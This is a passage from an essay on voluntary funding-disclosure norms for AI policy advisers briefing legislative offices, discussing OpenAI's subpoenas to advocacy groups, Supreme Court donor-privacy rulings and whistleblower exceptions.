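Disclosure may lead an aide to dismiss a good argument because of who paid for it. The survey of economists and the public suggests that this drawback could be large, although experiments on doctors and journal reviewers found little effect. An adviser can reduce this risk by giving the aide reasons that don't depend on trusting her, such as figures he can check. If her argument rests mainly on her own judgment, it is reasonable for him to give it somewhat less weight because of her interests.

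An aide may reject sound advice simply because the adviser's funder supports the other party, which is harder to defend. The norms can't prevent this, and an institute with a politically prominent funder will lose some influence by following them. It may lose more if a rival tells the aide about the funder first, but nobody has measured whether it does.

Disclosure norms can also put the institutes that follow them at a disadvantage. If two institutes are equally biased and only one discloses its funders, an aide may trust the silent one more, which rewards the worse behavior. Congressional offices could fix much of this by asking every outside adviser the same questions when arranging a call: who employs you, who are your main funders, do you own AI shares, and did anyone else review your advice? Institutes could also adopt the norms together, so that none of them has to go first.

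Penalties matter too. The AEA can withdraw its acceptance of a paper if the author failed to disclose something relevant, or post a public notice if it finds out after publication. A legislative office's simplest penalty is to stop consulting an adviser who hid a major funder.

The norms would be excessive if they applied to everyone in full. A student who calls her own senator's office as a volunteer can say, "I'm a student, nobody is paying me for this, and I don't own any AI shares." The AEA likewise asks authors with nothing to disclose to say so. Small groups should publish their main funders but could skip the summary of contacts. A reasonable cutoff might be 20 conversations a year, which would exempt most groups that advise only when someone calls them.

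### Offices that want confidential advice

An aide may not want anyone to know that his senator is considering an unpopular bill, and he may stop asking for help if advisers publish his questions. Most of the norms don't create this problem, because the adviser gives information about herself to the office and doesn't have to tell the public about the call.

Even without office names, readers of the summary of contacts could guess whom the institute advised if only one senator is known to be interested in a narrow subject. The institute could describe the subject more broadly or wait until the bill is public. It could also leave an item out for up to a year, as long as it says in the summary that it has held something back.

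An adviser may have good reasons to ask a legislator's office to keep an unfinished draft private, but she should be more careful about asking it to keep her role secret. If the aide can't tell his colleagues who wrote the draft, they can't consider how her interests may have shaped it.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Nonprofits have reason to worry about how an opponent could use their records. In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy served an OpenAI subpoena on Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode itself, which had three full-time employees. According to Goldman, the subpoenas arose from OpenAI's litigation with Elon Musk, in which Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. But OpenAI also asked for all of Calvin's private communications about SB 53, the California AI safety bill that Encode was working on.

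Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, received a similar demand. He said it was practically a demand for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had not "fully disclosed" its funding and that OpenAI wanted to know whether the group was working with its competitors. OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary said the aim was to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Kwon also said that using a sheriff was standard procedure and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. OpenAI could reasonably ask whether Musk was paying a group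 that had supported him in court, but it's much harder to see why it needed Calvin's messages about a state bill to find out.

Calvin said Musk did not fund Encode. The group refused to hand over any documents, and OpenAI had not responded by October. Johnston denied taking money from Musk and said he would have told OpenAI so "if you asked a single time," according to Futurism. He later said insurance brokers had refused to cover his nonprofit because of news coverage of the dispute.

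Courts can restrict demands for evidence. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reported that a magistrate judge made OpenAI wait for more material on Musk's $97.4 billion bid for the company, though that ruling wasn't about the nonprofits. In 2026, a jury rejected Musk's lawsuit because he had sued too late (PBS, *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), so the verdict didn't settle whether competitors had backed OpenAI's critics.

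A published list of funders would have given OpenAI less reason to ask who paid these groups. It wouldn't have protected their conversations with legislators, and a detailed log of those conversations would have given OpenAI more to demand. An institute that publishes a summary should therefore record only the date, the subject, the type of office and whether its researcher made a recommendation. It should also decide in advance how long to keep these notes, because it generally can't destroy relevant records once it expects a lawsuit.

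Publishing names can also expose donors and staff to harassment. Small donors can stay anonymous under the 10 percent threshold, and the summary doesn't name researchers. A main funder has less claim to anonymity, since its money could affect everything the institute does. If the institute has already promised to keep a large donor's name private, it should keep that promise but tell aides that the donor exists. The AEA similarly requires authors with nondisclosure agreements to mention the agreement and reveal as much as it allows.

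### Why the government can't simply require all this

The U.S. Supreme Court has long treated forced disclosure of a group's supporters as a threat to freedom of association. In NAACP v. Alabama (1958), it ruled that the state could not make the civil rights organization hand over its membership list, reasoning that forcing people to reveal their ties to an advocacy group can restrain association as effectively as more direct government action.

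The Court applied this reasoning to donors in 2021. California had required charities to give the attorney general the names and addresses of their major donors, saying this would help it investigate fraud. According to Justia's *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Court struck down the requirement, with three justices dissenting. Under its test, the government must have a sufficiently important interest and tailor the disclosure narrowly to it, though it doesn't have to choose the least restrictive option. California failed the test because it collected the names from every charity but didn't rely on them to start investigations. The Court ruled against the state even though it didn't intend to publish the names and the IRS already had them.

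In April 2026, the Supreme Court made such demands easier to challenge. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed donor information from First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a chain of anti-abortion pregnancy centers. The justices unanimously held that the group could sue in federal court without waiting for a state court to enforce the subpoena (Ropes & Gray, *Supreme Court Reinforces Donor Privacy Protections Permitting Immediate Federal Court Challenge*, 2026). The subpoena had already injured the group because it would deter donors (Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues, *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, 2026). Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that this chilling effect arises even if only government officials will see the names (Mother Jones, *Supreme Court Just Made It Harder to Investigate Anti-Abortion Crisis Pregnancy Centers*, 2026). The ruling did not decide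 whether the subpoena was lawful.

These decisions limit what governments can demand. They don't stop an institute from publishing a list of its funders or a researcher from naming them on a call. The decisions concern demands from state officials, so they don't settle what a private company such as OpenAI can ask for in a lawsuit.

A law that made everyone who speaks to a legislative aide list their donors would be at serious risk of being struck down, because it would cover students and small charities along with large institutes, much as California's rule covered every charity. A narrower law would have a better chance of surviving if it applied only to organizations that spend substantial sums on influencing legislation, and made them name only the funders who provide most of the money. It would resemble the disclosure that the Court upheld for paid lobbyists in Harriss.

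Voluntary norms are also flexible. An institute can make an exception for a donor who faces threats and change the 10 percent threshold if it turns out to be too high. But the advisers with the most to hide can ignore the norms.

### What company employees can't disclose

A safety researcher at an AI company may know about unreleased models, security weaknesses or customers that she has promised not to discuss. The norms don't require her to break that promise. She can still name her employer, mention her shares or stock options, and say whether the company reviewed her advice.

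She should also warn the aide that her answers may be incomplete. If she did this only when hiding something important, the warning could reveal a secret. She could avoid that by beginning every call with the same sentence: "I can't discuss some things about my company's work, so please don't assume I've told you everything relevant."

Whistleblowers need an exception. An employee who privately tells a congressional aide that her company is hiding a danger may lose her job if the company finds out. She shouldn't have to ask her employer for permission, put her name on a memo or appear in a summary of contacts. She should still tell the aide, in confidence, about interests that could affect her account, such as a lawsuit against the company or shares in a competitor. Legal protection can depend on what an employee reports and to whom, so she should speak to a lawyer first if she can.

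*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 twenty House Democrats pressed OpenAI over its firing of safety researchers and asked its chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, an employee who read about them could reasonably fear losing their job and hesitate to call a Senate office, even to answer a question about a bill.
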